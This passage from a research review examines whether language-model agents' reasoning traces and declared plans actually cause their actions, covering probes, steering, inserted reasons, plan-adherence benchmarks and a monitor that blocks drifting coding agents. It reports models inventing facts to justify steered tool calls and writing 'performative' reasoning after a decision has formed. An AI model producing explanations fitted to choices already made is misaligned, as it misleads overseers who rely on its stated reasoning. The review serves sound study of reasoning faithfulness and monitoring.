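Developers therefore have reason to have the system choose actions without using the text, since this is faster and often more accurate. Someone overseeing the car would prefer the action to depend on the text, because correcting a false statement helps only if the correction changes how the car moves. Waiting for the text can cause a long delay. Karnik and colleagues' steering took about 2.3 seconds per decision, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 32 metres. TacitVLA took 127 milliseconds, during which the same car travels less than two metres, although TacitVLA is also a smaller model.

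An explanation produced after the choice still has some use if it arrives before the movement is complete. *Drive the Thoughts* describes a 2026 monitor that checks, as a car drives, whether its planned path matches its stated reasoning. A mismatch is a warning even if the text did not cause the path, but a match is weaker evidence because a model that decides first can write an explanation to fit its choice.

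Better training text may reduce the conflict. Lin and colleagues rewrote their reasoning text to be shorter and to mention only what is relevant to the decision. With the new text, think-then-act reached 73.85% on navigation, just below decide-then-explain, and cut the average path error to 1.74 metres, the lowest of any version they tested. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* instead uses a critic that rewards consistency between a driving model's observations, reasoning and actions. Training with this critic made the reasoning more consistent and the car more robust in unfamiliar conditions.

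## Reasoning traces in language-model agents and when the decision forms

A driving model can often plan a path without relying on its reasoning text, because the car's recent motion already predicts much of that path. An agent that works through software tools has no such motion to predict from, so its written reasoning might matter more. But several studies from 2026 found that researchers could predict such an agent's choice before it wrote anything. Other studies found that changing the text changed the choice. Both findings hold up fairly well, sometimes for the same model on the same questions.

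### Tool calls that a probe predicts in advance

Esakkiraja and colleagues trained probes on two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, to predict whether the model would call a tool. The requests came from two benchmarks. When2Call mixes requests that a tool can answer with requests that no available tool can meet or that leave out information the tool needs. The other, built from the BFCL function-calling benchmark, mixes simple tool requests with requests for which the tools are irrelevant.

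Each probe computes

*ŷ* = σ(*w* · *x*),

where *x* is the activation at one layer and one position, *w* is a set of learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into a probability. The researchers trained separate probes at nine positions, from just before the first reasoning token to the first token after the reasoning. They scored each probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that it gives a higher probability to a random request that led to a tool call than to a random one that did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

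The best probes scored above 0.90 before the first reasoning token for all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 for three of them. The scores dipped about 5% of the way into the trace and were close to 1 again by the end. The early prediction matched the prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

A high score shows that the activations contain something that predicts the action, which could be a decision or just a fact about the request. For example, some When2Call requests come with no tools, and activations that encode the empty tool list are enough to predict that the model will not call a tool.

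Steering tests whether the signal has any effect. The researchers steered 100 requests each way, none of which they had used to compute the direction. The table shows the share of actions that flipped at the strongest setting with reasoning on.

| Model and benchmark | Steered towards a tool call | Steered away from a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
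| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

As a control, the researchers steered with a direction of similar size taken from an unrelated true-or-false task. This flipped no actions, so the flips depend on the steering direction and not just its size.

The control doesn't show that the decision existed before the reasoning, because the steering stayed on while the model wrote its trace and its tool call. Qwen3-4B's results suggest that the trace matters. With reasoning switched off, the same steering produced a tool call in 29% of the When2Call cases instead of 62%, and in 27% of the BFCL cases instead of 53%. If the early state had fixed the action, switching off the reasoning should have made little difference. A trace gives the steering many more tokens to act on, and every altered sentence becomes an input to the next one.

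### Reasons written to fit a steered choice

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each steered response with the unsteered one and gave it one of six labels. On When2Call, they gave the same label in 58 of the cases where steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool. In 53 of these, the response supported the call with an invented fact, setting or user wish. In the other five, it mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it on weak grounds, as in the song example. On BFCL, these two labels accounted for 37 of the 38 cases.

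Steering the model away from a tool call mostly produced hesitation. When a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered Qwen3-4B searched for one straight away. The steered model raised the concern that the tool's example gave a state as well as a city, wrote nearly three times as much, and asked the user for more details. The judges knew which way the researchers had steered the model, which may have influenced their labels.

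Cox and colleagues ran similar experiments on smaller chat models without special training in long reasoning. They asked four kinds of yes-or-no question, and their probe compared each activation with the difference between the average "yes" and average "no" activations. The early signal was nearly perfect for anachronisms and judgements about social behaviour, with AUROCs of at least 0.988. It was weakest for logic puzzles, at 0.69 to 0.88. Written reasoning also improved accuracy most on the logic puzzles, as one would expect if the models work out those answers as they write.

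Steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than equally strong steering at right angles to it. The control steering also flipped some answers, and at high strengths it flipped about half, because a model that can no longer follow a yes-or-no question answers at random.

Some of the flipped traces had sound premises but the wrong conclusion. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible. Cox and colleagues argue that such cases are evidence against the idea that steering works only by changing the reasoning. But they were still steering when the model wrote its answer, so the steering may have changed the answer directly. They suggest testing this by stopping the steering before the final phrase.

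Many of the flipped traces did not coherently justify the answer. When Cox and colleagues checked their automated judge on 200 random traces, it had originally labelled 47 as having false premises that supported the answer, 40 as having true premises that did not support it, and 108 as having false premises that did not support it. This last category was more common at higher steering strengths, so some of these models were probably becoming incoherent rather than rationalising.

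Steering had almost no effect on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried. The early probe scored above 0.9 on anachronisms and much lower on the other tasks, but even on anachronisms, steering flipped hardly more answers than the control did. They suggest that training a model to reason at length makes its answer depend more on the text, but that can't be the whole explanation, because steering did change the answers of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which are also reasoning models. The steering method may not suit GPT-OSS-20B. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering experiments because its architecture, which sends each token through only some parts of the network, requires a different technique.

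### An agent whose decision appears late

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) provides the clearest case of a decision that forms during the reasoning. Its agent follows a group conversation and must choose at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking is right only about 13% of the time. The agent's model, Qwen3-8B, can run with or without reasoning. Without reasoning, the agent spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent and missed 2.6% of the moments when it should have spoken. With reasoning, the first rate fell to 23.2%, but the second rose to 57.9%.

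Mendi and Bent compared their probes with a classifier that used only the words of the conversation. This comparison addresses the problem of the empty tool list, because a probe that only detects the request should do no better than that classifier.

| What the prediction used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Words of the conversation | 0.631 |
| Activations before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Activations 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through | 0.64 to 0.68 |
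| Activations at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |

For three-quarters of the trace, the activations predicted the decision hardly better than the words did. But in a copy of the model that the researchers had trained to answer directly, the decision was readable before the model produced any output, with an AUROC of 0.997. Training can therefore affect when the decision forms, even in models that start from the same weights.

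Part of the late jump may come from the text itself, because by the end of a trace the model may have written that it should stay silent, and a probe can detect that. Mendi and Bent give this warning about another of their probes, which reads the model's stated reason for speaking, but it applies here too. The measurements also come from only 196 short excerpts. On full conversations, though, the activations before the reasoning predicted the decision modestly better than the words alone.

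The early activations contained more information than the later ones about the kind of situation, such as a factual error to correct or a term to define. A probe choosing among five kinds averaged 50.6% accuracy before the reasoning and 33.5% at the end (chance is 20%). This is consistent with an agent that recognises the situation first and works out what to do about it while writing.

Mendi and Bent then altered the traces. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of the decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Nearly all the changes were from silence to speaking, which is what the model does when it has no reasoning. Disturbing the trace seems to return the agent to this default regardless of what the trace said, so the truncation test alone could overstate how much the content matters. The 12.6-percentage-point difference between the two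 figures is a better measure because it shows how many more decisions stay the same when half of the real reasoning is kept than when filler replaces all of it.

The same problem undermined an attempt to train the agent to depend on its reasoning. The reward for each decision was

*r* = [1 if the decision is correct, otherwise 0] × (1 + 0.3 · *dep*),

where *dep* is 1 if finishing the reasoning changes the decision that the agent would have made from a shortened version, and 0 otherwise. Over three training runs, the difference between filler and truncation was 6.3 to 11.0 points, no better than before training. An agent can earn this bonus by needing some text to be there, without making any more use of what it says.

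### The commitment point in a grid world

Researchers can interrupt an agent and make it choose, instead of training a probe to recognize a decision in its activations. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, interrupted GPT-OSS-20B this way in a text maze on a 9×9 grid. The agent has to fetch a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. Before each move it writes a reasoning trace, typically about 1,500 tokens long.

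The researchers cut each trace at up to 80 places, added a prompt for an immediate answer, and recorded the probability of each of the four moves. Let *â*ₖ be the most probable move after the *k*th cut. The commitment point is

*k** = min { *k* : *â*ⱼ = *â*ₖ for every *j* ≥ *k* },

the earliest cut after which the preferred move never changes.

Over 1,276 decisions, the median commitment point was 0.49 of the way through the trace. The average probability of the move the agent eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. The probabilities rose almost identically in traces that had not yet mentioned a possible move, so the agent was not just repeating a move it had already named. In the 753 decisions where the text clearly announced a choice, the preference had almost always settled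 before the announcement, by a median of 523 tokens.

By this definition, every trace has a commitment point, even one in which the preference changes at random until the last cut. The point can also be identified only in hindsight, since even when the agent gave its eventual move a probability above 0.9, there was still an 8.9% chance that its preference would change again later. After the commitment point, the agent did more than repeat earlier reasoning. The share of sentences about reading the grid fell from 68% before the point to 29% after it, while the share about working out a solution rose from 25% to 45%.

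Okcu and colleagues tested whether the preference changes when the agent notices that it has misread the maze. They repeatedly asked the model whether each neighbouring square was a wall, whether it held the key and whether the door was open. Only 14 of the 682 changes in the preferred move coincided with a change in whether any of these answers was correct. In three cases from a separate test, the model correctly reported a wall and then chose to walk into it.

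The belief-action gap of the title measures this kind of failure:

*R* = max_b E[*g*(*b*)] − E[*g*(*a*)],

where *a* is the agent's move, *b* ranges over all four moves, and *g* is the estimated value to the agent of the position that a move leads to. The average E runs over the positions that a probe suggests the agent might be in. The gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after it, even though the probes located the agent less precisely after reasoning. Reasoning seems to have brought the move into line with what the model had registered about the maze, without giving it a clearer picture. These figures are rough, because the method that estimated *g* from the agent's own moves predicted only 45.2% of new moves correctly.

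### Moving the choice by changing the text

In 396 cases, Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with the first 10%, 50% or 90% of a trace from another decision that had ended in a different move. At all three lengths, the agent gave the borrowed trace's move an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67. It gave the move it had originally made from that prompt 0.13 to 0.17. Adding an instruction to ignore the mismatched reasoning changed the choice in only 5.8% of cases.

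The borrowed trace describes a different position, so it may have worked by misleading the agent about the current position rather than by giving reasons for a move. The shortest excerpts also had an oddly large effect, given that the eventual move averaged a probability of only 0.35 over the first tenth of ordinary traces. The decisions in this experiment may therefore not be typical.

A second experiment changed much less. At 240 points in various traces, the researchers inserted a sentence in which the agent seems to double-check the grid and finds that its second choice is "the correct move". They then made the agent choose immediately. The results below exclude cases where the agent would have ended up making the inserted move anyway.

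| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Share that switched to the inserted move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time, so the effect came mainly from the sentence's content.

These percentages describe the agent's preference immediately after the insertion. The agent had no chance to look at the grid again and reject the claim, as Khanzadeh's agent often did with planted errors. If it could have kept writing, the inserted sentence might have changed far fewer of its actual moves. Some of the switching may also be simple copying, of the kind Garcia found in small models.

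Editing the activations had much less effect than editing the text. Okcu and colleagues edited the last 12 tokens before the forced choice, where a probe could predict how settled the agent's preference was. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with the true values, compared with 0.64 for predictions from the length of the trace. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction. Replacing the entire state of those tokens at one layer with the state from another decision worked in at most 20.8% of cases.

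These edits missed whatever carried the choice, but the activations still matter, since text can affect a later token only through them. The probe measured how settled the agent's preference was, which may depend on different activations from the preferred move itself. The model was also GPT-OSS-20B, which Cox and colleagues could not steer either, and Okcu and colleagues know of no steering direction that works on it.

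### Training an agent to resist a wrong reason

How far an agent follows a planted reason also depends on its training. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B pairs of actions in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. Each pair contained an expert's action and one from the model itself, in random order. The model wrote its own reasoning and received a reward for choosing the expert's action. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

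The researchers then tested the model on 400 new pairs. In one condition it reasoned freely, in another it had to choose without reasoning, and in a third they inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action as though the model had written it.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with its own reasoning | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Correct with no reasoning | 46.25% | 80.75% |
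| Correct with an inserted wrong reason | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Follows the inserted wrong reason | 81.75% | 28.25% |

Before training, the model's own reasoning did not improve its accuracy, yet the model nearly always followed a planted argument. After training, its own reasoning added almost six points to its accuracy, and it followed planted arguments far less often. Training therefore made the model more dependent on its reasoning as measured by removing that reasoning, but less dependent as measured by planting an argument.

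The trained model was also much better at choosing without any text, which probably explains part of its resistance to the wrong argument. Similarly, the surest moves in the grid world were the hardest to overturn. The last two rows do not add up to 100% because the trained model chose neither action in about a fifth of the cases, so the wrong argument did some harm even when the model didn't follow it.

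Reasoning also played a role during training here. Liu and colleagues repeated the training without asking the model to reason about the pairs, then put both versions through the same further training. On a set of simulated science experiments, the version that had never reasoned about the pairs scored 28.12 out of 100, and the other scored 34.63. On unfamiliar household tasks, the version without reasoning scored slightly higher, at 92.54% compared with 91.54%.

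### Easy questions, hard questions and single sentences

Most of the work on when an answer forms uses exam questions, which make it easier to compare difficulty. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science problems that take several steps. At each stage of a trace, they used a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations, made the model answer immediately, and had a separate language model report whether the trace so far pointed to an answer.

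On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were usually right from the start, long before the reader could tell the answer. On the harder questions, all three began near chance and improved together. The mismatch is the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose. For DeepSeek-R1, it averaged 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the contrast was weaker, at 0.435 and 0.227.

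The paper calls this mismatch *performative* reasoning. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 has to explain the term "New World Order". The probe gives the final answer over 90% probability from the first step, but the model writes that it needs to recall the term and goes through all four options three times. In another example, about Python, the probe at first favours an answer that was right for an older version. The difference between versions appears in the text at step 38, and the probe's prediction changes at about the same time.

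*Performative* may be too strong a word for some of these traces, because checking an answer one already favours is not pretence, and a trace can omit the model's confidence without being false. Still, the extra text contributed little to the answers. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence cut token use on the recall questions by 68% and kept 97% of the accuracy.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the individual sentence at which the answer forms. They cut each trace after every sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence *p*ᵢ after sentence *i*. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

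*i** = argmaxᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁).

This differs from the commitment point in the grid world, which marks the last change of preference rather than the largest jump. On a set of competition maths problems, the largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The model was GPT-OSS-20B, whose preferences had settled only gradually in the maze. According to Scalena and colleagues, *Thought Anchors*, by Bogdan and colleagues, blocked attention between reasoning steps and also found that a small share of the sentences had an outsized influence on the answer.

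The boundary's position varied most between model families. Google's Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of the trace, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues conclude that the model matters more than question difficulty, while Boppana and colleagues emphasise difficulty. The way each group chose its traces may explain much of the disagreement. Scalena and colleagues dropped every trace where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removes most of the easy questions that produced the contrast in *Reasoning Theater*. They also kept only traces in which reasoning substantially raised the model's confidence, which may have made the jumps look sharper.

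To test whether the text after the boundary still affected the answer, they changed some of its numbers by up to five. With 20% of the numbers changed, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs. When they cut the trace at the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers *before* it, the answer stayed the same in 61%. They call the later text *epiphenomenal*, meaning a by-product with little or no effect. But changing half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the later text still has some influence. Part of that effect may come from the model copying an altered final answer.

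The two groups also interpret phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" differently. Boppana and colleagues found that reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were less than half as common in traces where the probe was confident throughout, and they infer that these moments usually reflect real uncertainty. Scalena and colleagues often found hedging after the boundary, when cutting the trace no longer changed the answer. A "wait" is therefore some evidence that the model is still uncertain overall, but weak evidence that its answer is about to change.

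### How early prediction and later influence fit together

The same models showed both effects on Cox and colleagues' anachronism questions. A probe could predict the answers almost perfectly in advance, yet misleading reasoning overturned most of them. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as formed early but "held defeasibly", meaning later considerations can still overturn them.

A simple sum shows how this can happen. The log odds of an action are log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is its probability. They are zero when the action is as likely as not, and positive when it is more likely. Let *L*₀ be the log odds before any reasoning, and let each sentence of the trace add an amount *e*ᵢ, which may be negative:

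*L* = *L*₀ + *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ.

The agent takes the action if its log-odds, *L*, end up positive. Suppose *L* starts at *L*₀ = 2, a probability of about 88%, and the total change from the agent's own sentences is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1.5. Someone who knows only the early leaning will predict the action correctly 91% of the time. Deleting the text changes the action in the other 9% of cases. But if a researcher inserts a sentence that lowers *L* by 3, the agent goes against its early leaning 75% of the time.

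The same sum gives roughly the pattern that Okcu and colleagues found in the grid world. With only two options, a sentence that contributes −3 to the sum reverses every preference below about 95% and none above it. Real sentences differ in how persuasive they are, so the share of switches falls more gradually as the agent becomes more certain.

The early leaning can also affect the action through the text. An agent that leans towards calling a tool will tend to write about how to call it. Suppose its early state leads it to argue for the call 95% of the time, and it always takes the action it argues for. The action then depends entirely on the text, but a probe of the early state could still predict it with 95% accuracy before the first word, because that state predicts what the agent will write.

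The steering experiments probably involve both routes. Steering flipped more of Qwen3-4B's tool calls when the model could reason first, which suggests much of the effect passed through what it wrote. The other model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then denied it, so it must have reached its answer some other way.

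## Whether agents carry out the tool-use plans they declare

A reasoning trace usually comes just before the action it concerns, but a declared plan also has to influence actions dozens of steps later. By then the agent has read files, web pages and error messages that it had not seen when it wrote the plan.

In the usual arrangement, a planner writes a list of steps and an executor, often the same language model, receives the list as text. The executor runs a loop known as ReAct, in which it reasons briefly, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses again. At step *t* it draws its action from

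P(*a*ₜ | *x*, *c*, *h*ₜ),

where *x* is the task, *c* the plan and *h*ₜ the record of everything the agent has done and seen so far. The plan stays the same length while the record grows, and nothing in the software compares the action with the plan.

### Adherence and causation

An agent *adheres* to a plan when its actions match the plan's steps. The plan *causes* those actions if the agent would have acted differently under another plan.

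An agent can follow its plan without the plan affecting its actions. Suppose a customer wants to return a lamp, and the agent plans to look up the order, check the returns policy and issue a refund. If the refund tool needs an order number and the agent always checks the policy before paying, it will take these steps in this order with or without the plan. A plan can also cause an action when the agent doesn't fully follow it. Suppose an agent plans to search a user's email and then the calendar, but skips the email and goes straight to the calendar. If it would never have searched the calendar without the plan, the plan caused that search.

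### How often agents keep to a declared plan

Oota and colleagues measured adherence to declared plans in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. They used four benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks), Mind2Web and WebArena (website tasks), and SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs). In the first condition, the model ran the ordinary loop with no plan. In the second, it chose a type of plan, wrote the plan out and then ran the same loop with the plan in view. In the third, code sent the task to a program built for the declared type.

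The plans were of four types. A predefined plan is a fixed list of steps, and a sequential plan may change after each step. A hierarchical plan divides the goal into subgoals, each with its own steps. In a search plan, the agent proposes several complete attempts and keeps the best.

For runs where the plan was in view, a rule-based verifier discarded any plan text that did not describe an action, then tried to match each remaining step to an action the agent took, of the right kind and on the right object. It counted the plan as followed only if every step had a match in the declared order. A plan could still count as followed if the agent took extra actions between steps or if its actions failed.

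Agents kept the declared structure in 12.1% to 67.9% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. The paper's abstract gives 22–45% for three of the benchmarks, but Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench is well below that range. Rates on WebArena, which the abstract leaves out, ranged from 42.2% to 67.9%.

DeepSeek was less likely to carry out longer plans in full. On Mind2Web, it did so for 39.2% of plans with four or five steps, 10.0% of those with eight to ten, and 5.9% of those with more than ten. Some of this drop is expected, because missing one step means the plan wasn't carried out in full. If each step independently has probability *q* of being carried out as declared, a plan of *n* steps is carried out in full with probability *q*ⁿ. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek carried out 36.7% of plans with four or five steps, which implies a *q* of about 0.80. With the same *q*, it would carry out 23.5% of plans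 with six or seven steps. It actually carried out 21.4%, so it was hardly more likely to miss any given step of the longer plans.

Gemma's rate on the same tasks fell from 49.6% to 4.8%, whereas the same calculation predicts 36%. Its longer plans were mostly hierarchical, and it carried out only 0.8% of those, so the type of plan may matter as much as the length.

These percentages are rough because people often disagree about whether a messy run followed its plan. Two people who judged 100 ALFWorld runs agreed on 71 of them, a Cohen's kappa of 0.35 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The verifier agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other.

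### What enforcement adds

According to the abstract, programs matched to the plan type nearly doubled the success rate on ALFWorld, to 0.92 from 0.48. On SWE-bench Verified the rate was 0.44 with such programs and 0.36 without them. Both pairs of figures are for DeepSeek.

| How DeepSeek worked | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| Plan in view as text | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
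| Predefined program on every task | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Program for the type the model declared | 72.1% | 41.5% | 46.0% |
| Best single program on every task | 91.8% (search) | 44.2% (hierarchical) | 58.0% (search) |
| No plan, three attempts, a judge picks one | 52.6% | 41.0% | 45.2% |

The 0.92 comes from running the search program on every ALFWorld task, whatever type of plan the model had declared. When the software followed the declared plan type, success was 72.1%, still 24 points higher than when the plan was shown as text. On WebArena, the same change did not improve success.

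The search program also gets more attempts. It carries out three or four plans on average, each in a freshly reset environment, and a judge model picks the most promising result. An agent can't do this when its actions are irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Extra attempts explain only a little of DeepSeek's gain on ALFWorld. Three runs without a plan reached 52.6% when the same kind of judge picked the result, and 60.0% when any success among the three counted. For Qwen, counting any success gave 75.8%, close to the 79.6% it achieved with search. The hierarchical program had no comparable control, although it makes many more model calls than the ordinary loop.

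The predefined program comes closest to testing enforcement alone, because it works through one fixed list once, without replanning. It raised DeepSeek's score by 7.6 points on ALFWorld and 1.2 on SWE-bench, but lowered it by 10 points on WebArena. Gemma's ALFWorld score rose far more, from 15.3% to 51.5%. Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate enforcement, since the program has its own prompts and writes its own plans.

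"Enforcement" also overstates what these programs do. The software controls the order in which it hands out the steps, but the prompts for three of the four types describe each step as "a HINT, not a rigid script" and instruct the executor to ignore it if the task needs something else. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's hierarchical program completed 16.3% of its planned steps and finished the whole plan in 0.5% of runs. It was still the most successful program on that benchmark, so its success did not come from the agent carrying out the plan.

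The choice of plan type had little to do with the task either. Oota and colleagues compared each model's success under its own declarations with the success expected if those declarations were shuffled among the tasks. They found no reliable difference for any model on any benchmark. When a model declares a hierarchical plan, it is therefore mostly because it tends to declare hierarchical plans in general.

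### Changing the plan

An adherence score compares an agent's actions with its plan, but the two can match without the plan causing the actions, because both depend on the task. This is especially likely when the same model writes the plan and carries it out. An experimenter can remove that explanation by giving the agent a different plan for the same task, since a difference in its actions can't then come from a difference in the task.

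*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether coding agents follow a plan, using 16,991 runs of SWE-agent, a widely used program for fixing software bugs, with four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. SWE-agent's standard plan is to navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. The developers wrote this plan, not the agent, but like a declared plan it reaches the executor as text that nothing enforces.

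There were eight settings. Besides the standard plan and no plan, Liu and colleagues left out reproduction, left out validation, added runs of the project's existing tests, added a written summary, moved reproduction after the patch, or repeated the standard plan every five steps. They scored compliance as

PC = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3).

Coverage is the share of the planned phases that appear in the run. Order is the share whose first appearances follow the planned sequence. Fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that are not in the plan. In one example, the agent writes tests before it looks at the code, so three of the four phases are in order and the score is 0.75^(1/3), or 0.91. Another agent skips reproduction and validation, which are half of the planned phases, and still scores 0.63.

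Removing the plan lowered success rates for all four models, but their compliance with the plan didn't predict how much they depended on it. Devstral-small had the highest compliance, about 0.9, yet its success rate fell little because it mostly went through the same four phases without being told to. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest compliance, 0.72 to 0.76, and its success rate fell the most.

Leaving out one phase also lowered success for most models. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan is worse than no plan, but the evidence is uneven. DeepSeek-V3 lost only a little when the plan omitted validation. DeepSeek-R1's sharp drop without the reproduction phase looks like a different problem, because in 349 runs it wrote its tool calls in the wrong format until the software stopped the run. It did the same in 413 runs when the plan merely asked for a summary at the end. Changing the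 plan also changes the prompt, which can disrupt an agent for reasons unrelated to planning.

Repeating the plan every five steps improved success for every model, though only DeepSeek-V3 followed the plan more closely. Liu and colleagues suggest that reminders stop the agent from drifting into irrelevant subgoals. They did not compare the reminders with a neutral message at the same intervals, which would show whether the plan itself was responsible.

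Chance differences between runs limit all these comparisons. When Liu and colleagues ran the standard plan three times, between 99 and 213 of the 500 problems changed outcome, depending on the model. They repeated the analysis on only the problems whose outcome had stayed the same and found the same main patterns.

### Two plans and a default

In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) ran a more tightly controlled experiment, using 160 tasks in which an agent could usefully look up either of two pieces of information first, such as two of a customer's orders. They ran the agent on each task with no plan and with each of two plans that differed only in the words that set the priority.

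On the retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna looked up item A first in 90.9% of runs with the plan that favoured A, 84.9% with no plan, and 0.3% with the plan that favoured B. The effect of switching plans is the sum of two differences:

(A plan − B plan) = (A plan − no plan) + (no plan − B plan)

or 90.6 = 6.0 + 84.6 percentage points. Deleting the A plan would therefore show only a six-point effect, much as removing the trace did in the earlier worked example.

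The default choice can depend on the order in which records are listed. In a follow-up, A was the first record in the customer's account and B the last. Without a plan, Luna chose A 96.7% of the time in this order and never when the list was reversed. Deleting the A plan therefore reduced Luna's choice of A by 3.3 points in the original order and by 100 points in the reversed order, although the plan, the task and the records were the same. Switching between the two plans changed how often Luna chose A by 100 points in either order.

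This is strong evidence that a plan can control what an agent does next. It is weaker evidence for the value of planning, because a single sentence stating the priority controlled the agent's next step nearly as much as a full plan did. The choice also did not clearly affect the outcome. In a smaller set of retail tasks that Luna ran to the end, it succeeded 77.8% of the time with the A plan, 75.6% with the B plan and 80.0% with neither plan.

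The agents in these tests were also choosing early on between two harmless options. A plan probably has more influence there than forty steps later, when it conflicts with what the agent would normally do. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) reports that keeping the plan in a Llama model's input strongly changed the first computation after the plan, but had a much smaller effect after one further action and its result. This does not necessarily mean the model had lost the plan. When the researchers compressed the agent's history, preserving only the plan did not restore performance, so an agent also needs a record of what it has done.

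### Learned workflows

With no plan, the coding agents fell back on workflows they had learned in training. GPT-5 mini followed much of the standard sequence, often without reproducing the bug. The two DeepSeek models mostly navigated to the code and patched it. Some agents also kept to their learned workflows when the plan differed from them. When the plan left out reproduction, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still often reproduced the bug, though less consistently than with no plan. When the plan put reproduction after the patch, Devstral-small still did it first.

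An agent that has learned a workflow will appear to follow any plan that lists the steps it would take anyway, so its adherence is easy to misread until someone gives it an unusual plan. It may still take a step that has been deleted from the plan, and it may skip an added step that isn't part of its learned workflow.

An agent's good record of following plans on a familiar benchmark may partly reflect what it has memorised. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 problems from SWE-bench Pro, which is harder and less likely to overlap with the models' training data. Compliance was 13% lower on average, and the DeepSeek models spent most of their effort alternating between reading code and patching it.

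None of these experiments swapped a plan an agent had just declared for a different one and then followed the whole run. Oota and colleagues studied declared plans but did not vary the plans' content while holding the executor fixed. Liu and colleagues varied plans that developers had written. Li and colleagues came closest, since Luna prepared the plans for their main experiment and was also one of the agents that received them, but they mainly measured the first choice.

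### Revising a plan and neglecting it

An agent that departs from its plan may be right to do so. Liu and colleagues examined bugs that agents fixed only without a plan. Under the standard plan, the agent wrote a faulty test to reproduce the bug, then kept patching the code to pass that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug, perhaps because it remembered the solution from training. An agent that noticed the bad test and abandoned the step would have scored lower on compliance but done better work.

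Most of the plans that DeepSeek declared on ALFWorld were sequential, a type that Oota and colleagues define as open to revision after each result. Their verifier nevertheless compared the actions with the original plan, so it may have counted some properly revised plans as broken. They also had a language model score adherence to the most recent plan without penalising valid revisions, so the same run could score badly on the first measure and well on the second.

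A list of actions alone doesn't show whether an agent revised its plan or ignored it. In one ALFWorld run, the plan named two places where a tomato might be. The agent opened the fridge, then went to the countertop and took a tomato. The fridge presumably had none, but readers can't confirm this because the published trace lists only the actions.

A better log would store each version of the plan, each tool result and each action in the order they occurred. An agent has clearly revised its plan when a result contradicts something the plan assumed, the agent writes a new plan, and its next actions follow the new plan. It has clearly neglected its plan when it skips a planned step although nothing it has seen is relevant to that step. If the new plan appears only after the agent has departed from the old one, the agent may have written it to fit what it had already done.

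Agents don't always write down their reasons, and the ones they write may be false, so the log may need to be backed up by an experiment. Shah's replay software lets an investigator return the agent to the moment before it departed from the plan and replace the surprising result with the expected one. If the agent now keeps to the plan, the surprising result caused the departure. If it skips the step either way, the investigator could restate the plan at that point and run the agent again. An agent that had lost track of the step should now carry it out, while a learned habit of skipping it may well persist.

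Telling drift from sensible revision matters more when software intervenes as soon as an agent departs from its plan. *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026) describes LivePlan, in which a stronger model monitors a coding agent and can block actions that drift off course. It allows at most five such interventions in a row, so that repeated blocking can't stall the agent indefinitely. A monitor that mistakes a sensible revision for drift could still use all five to push the agent back towards a plan that no longer fits.

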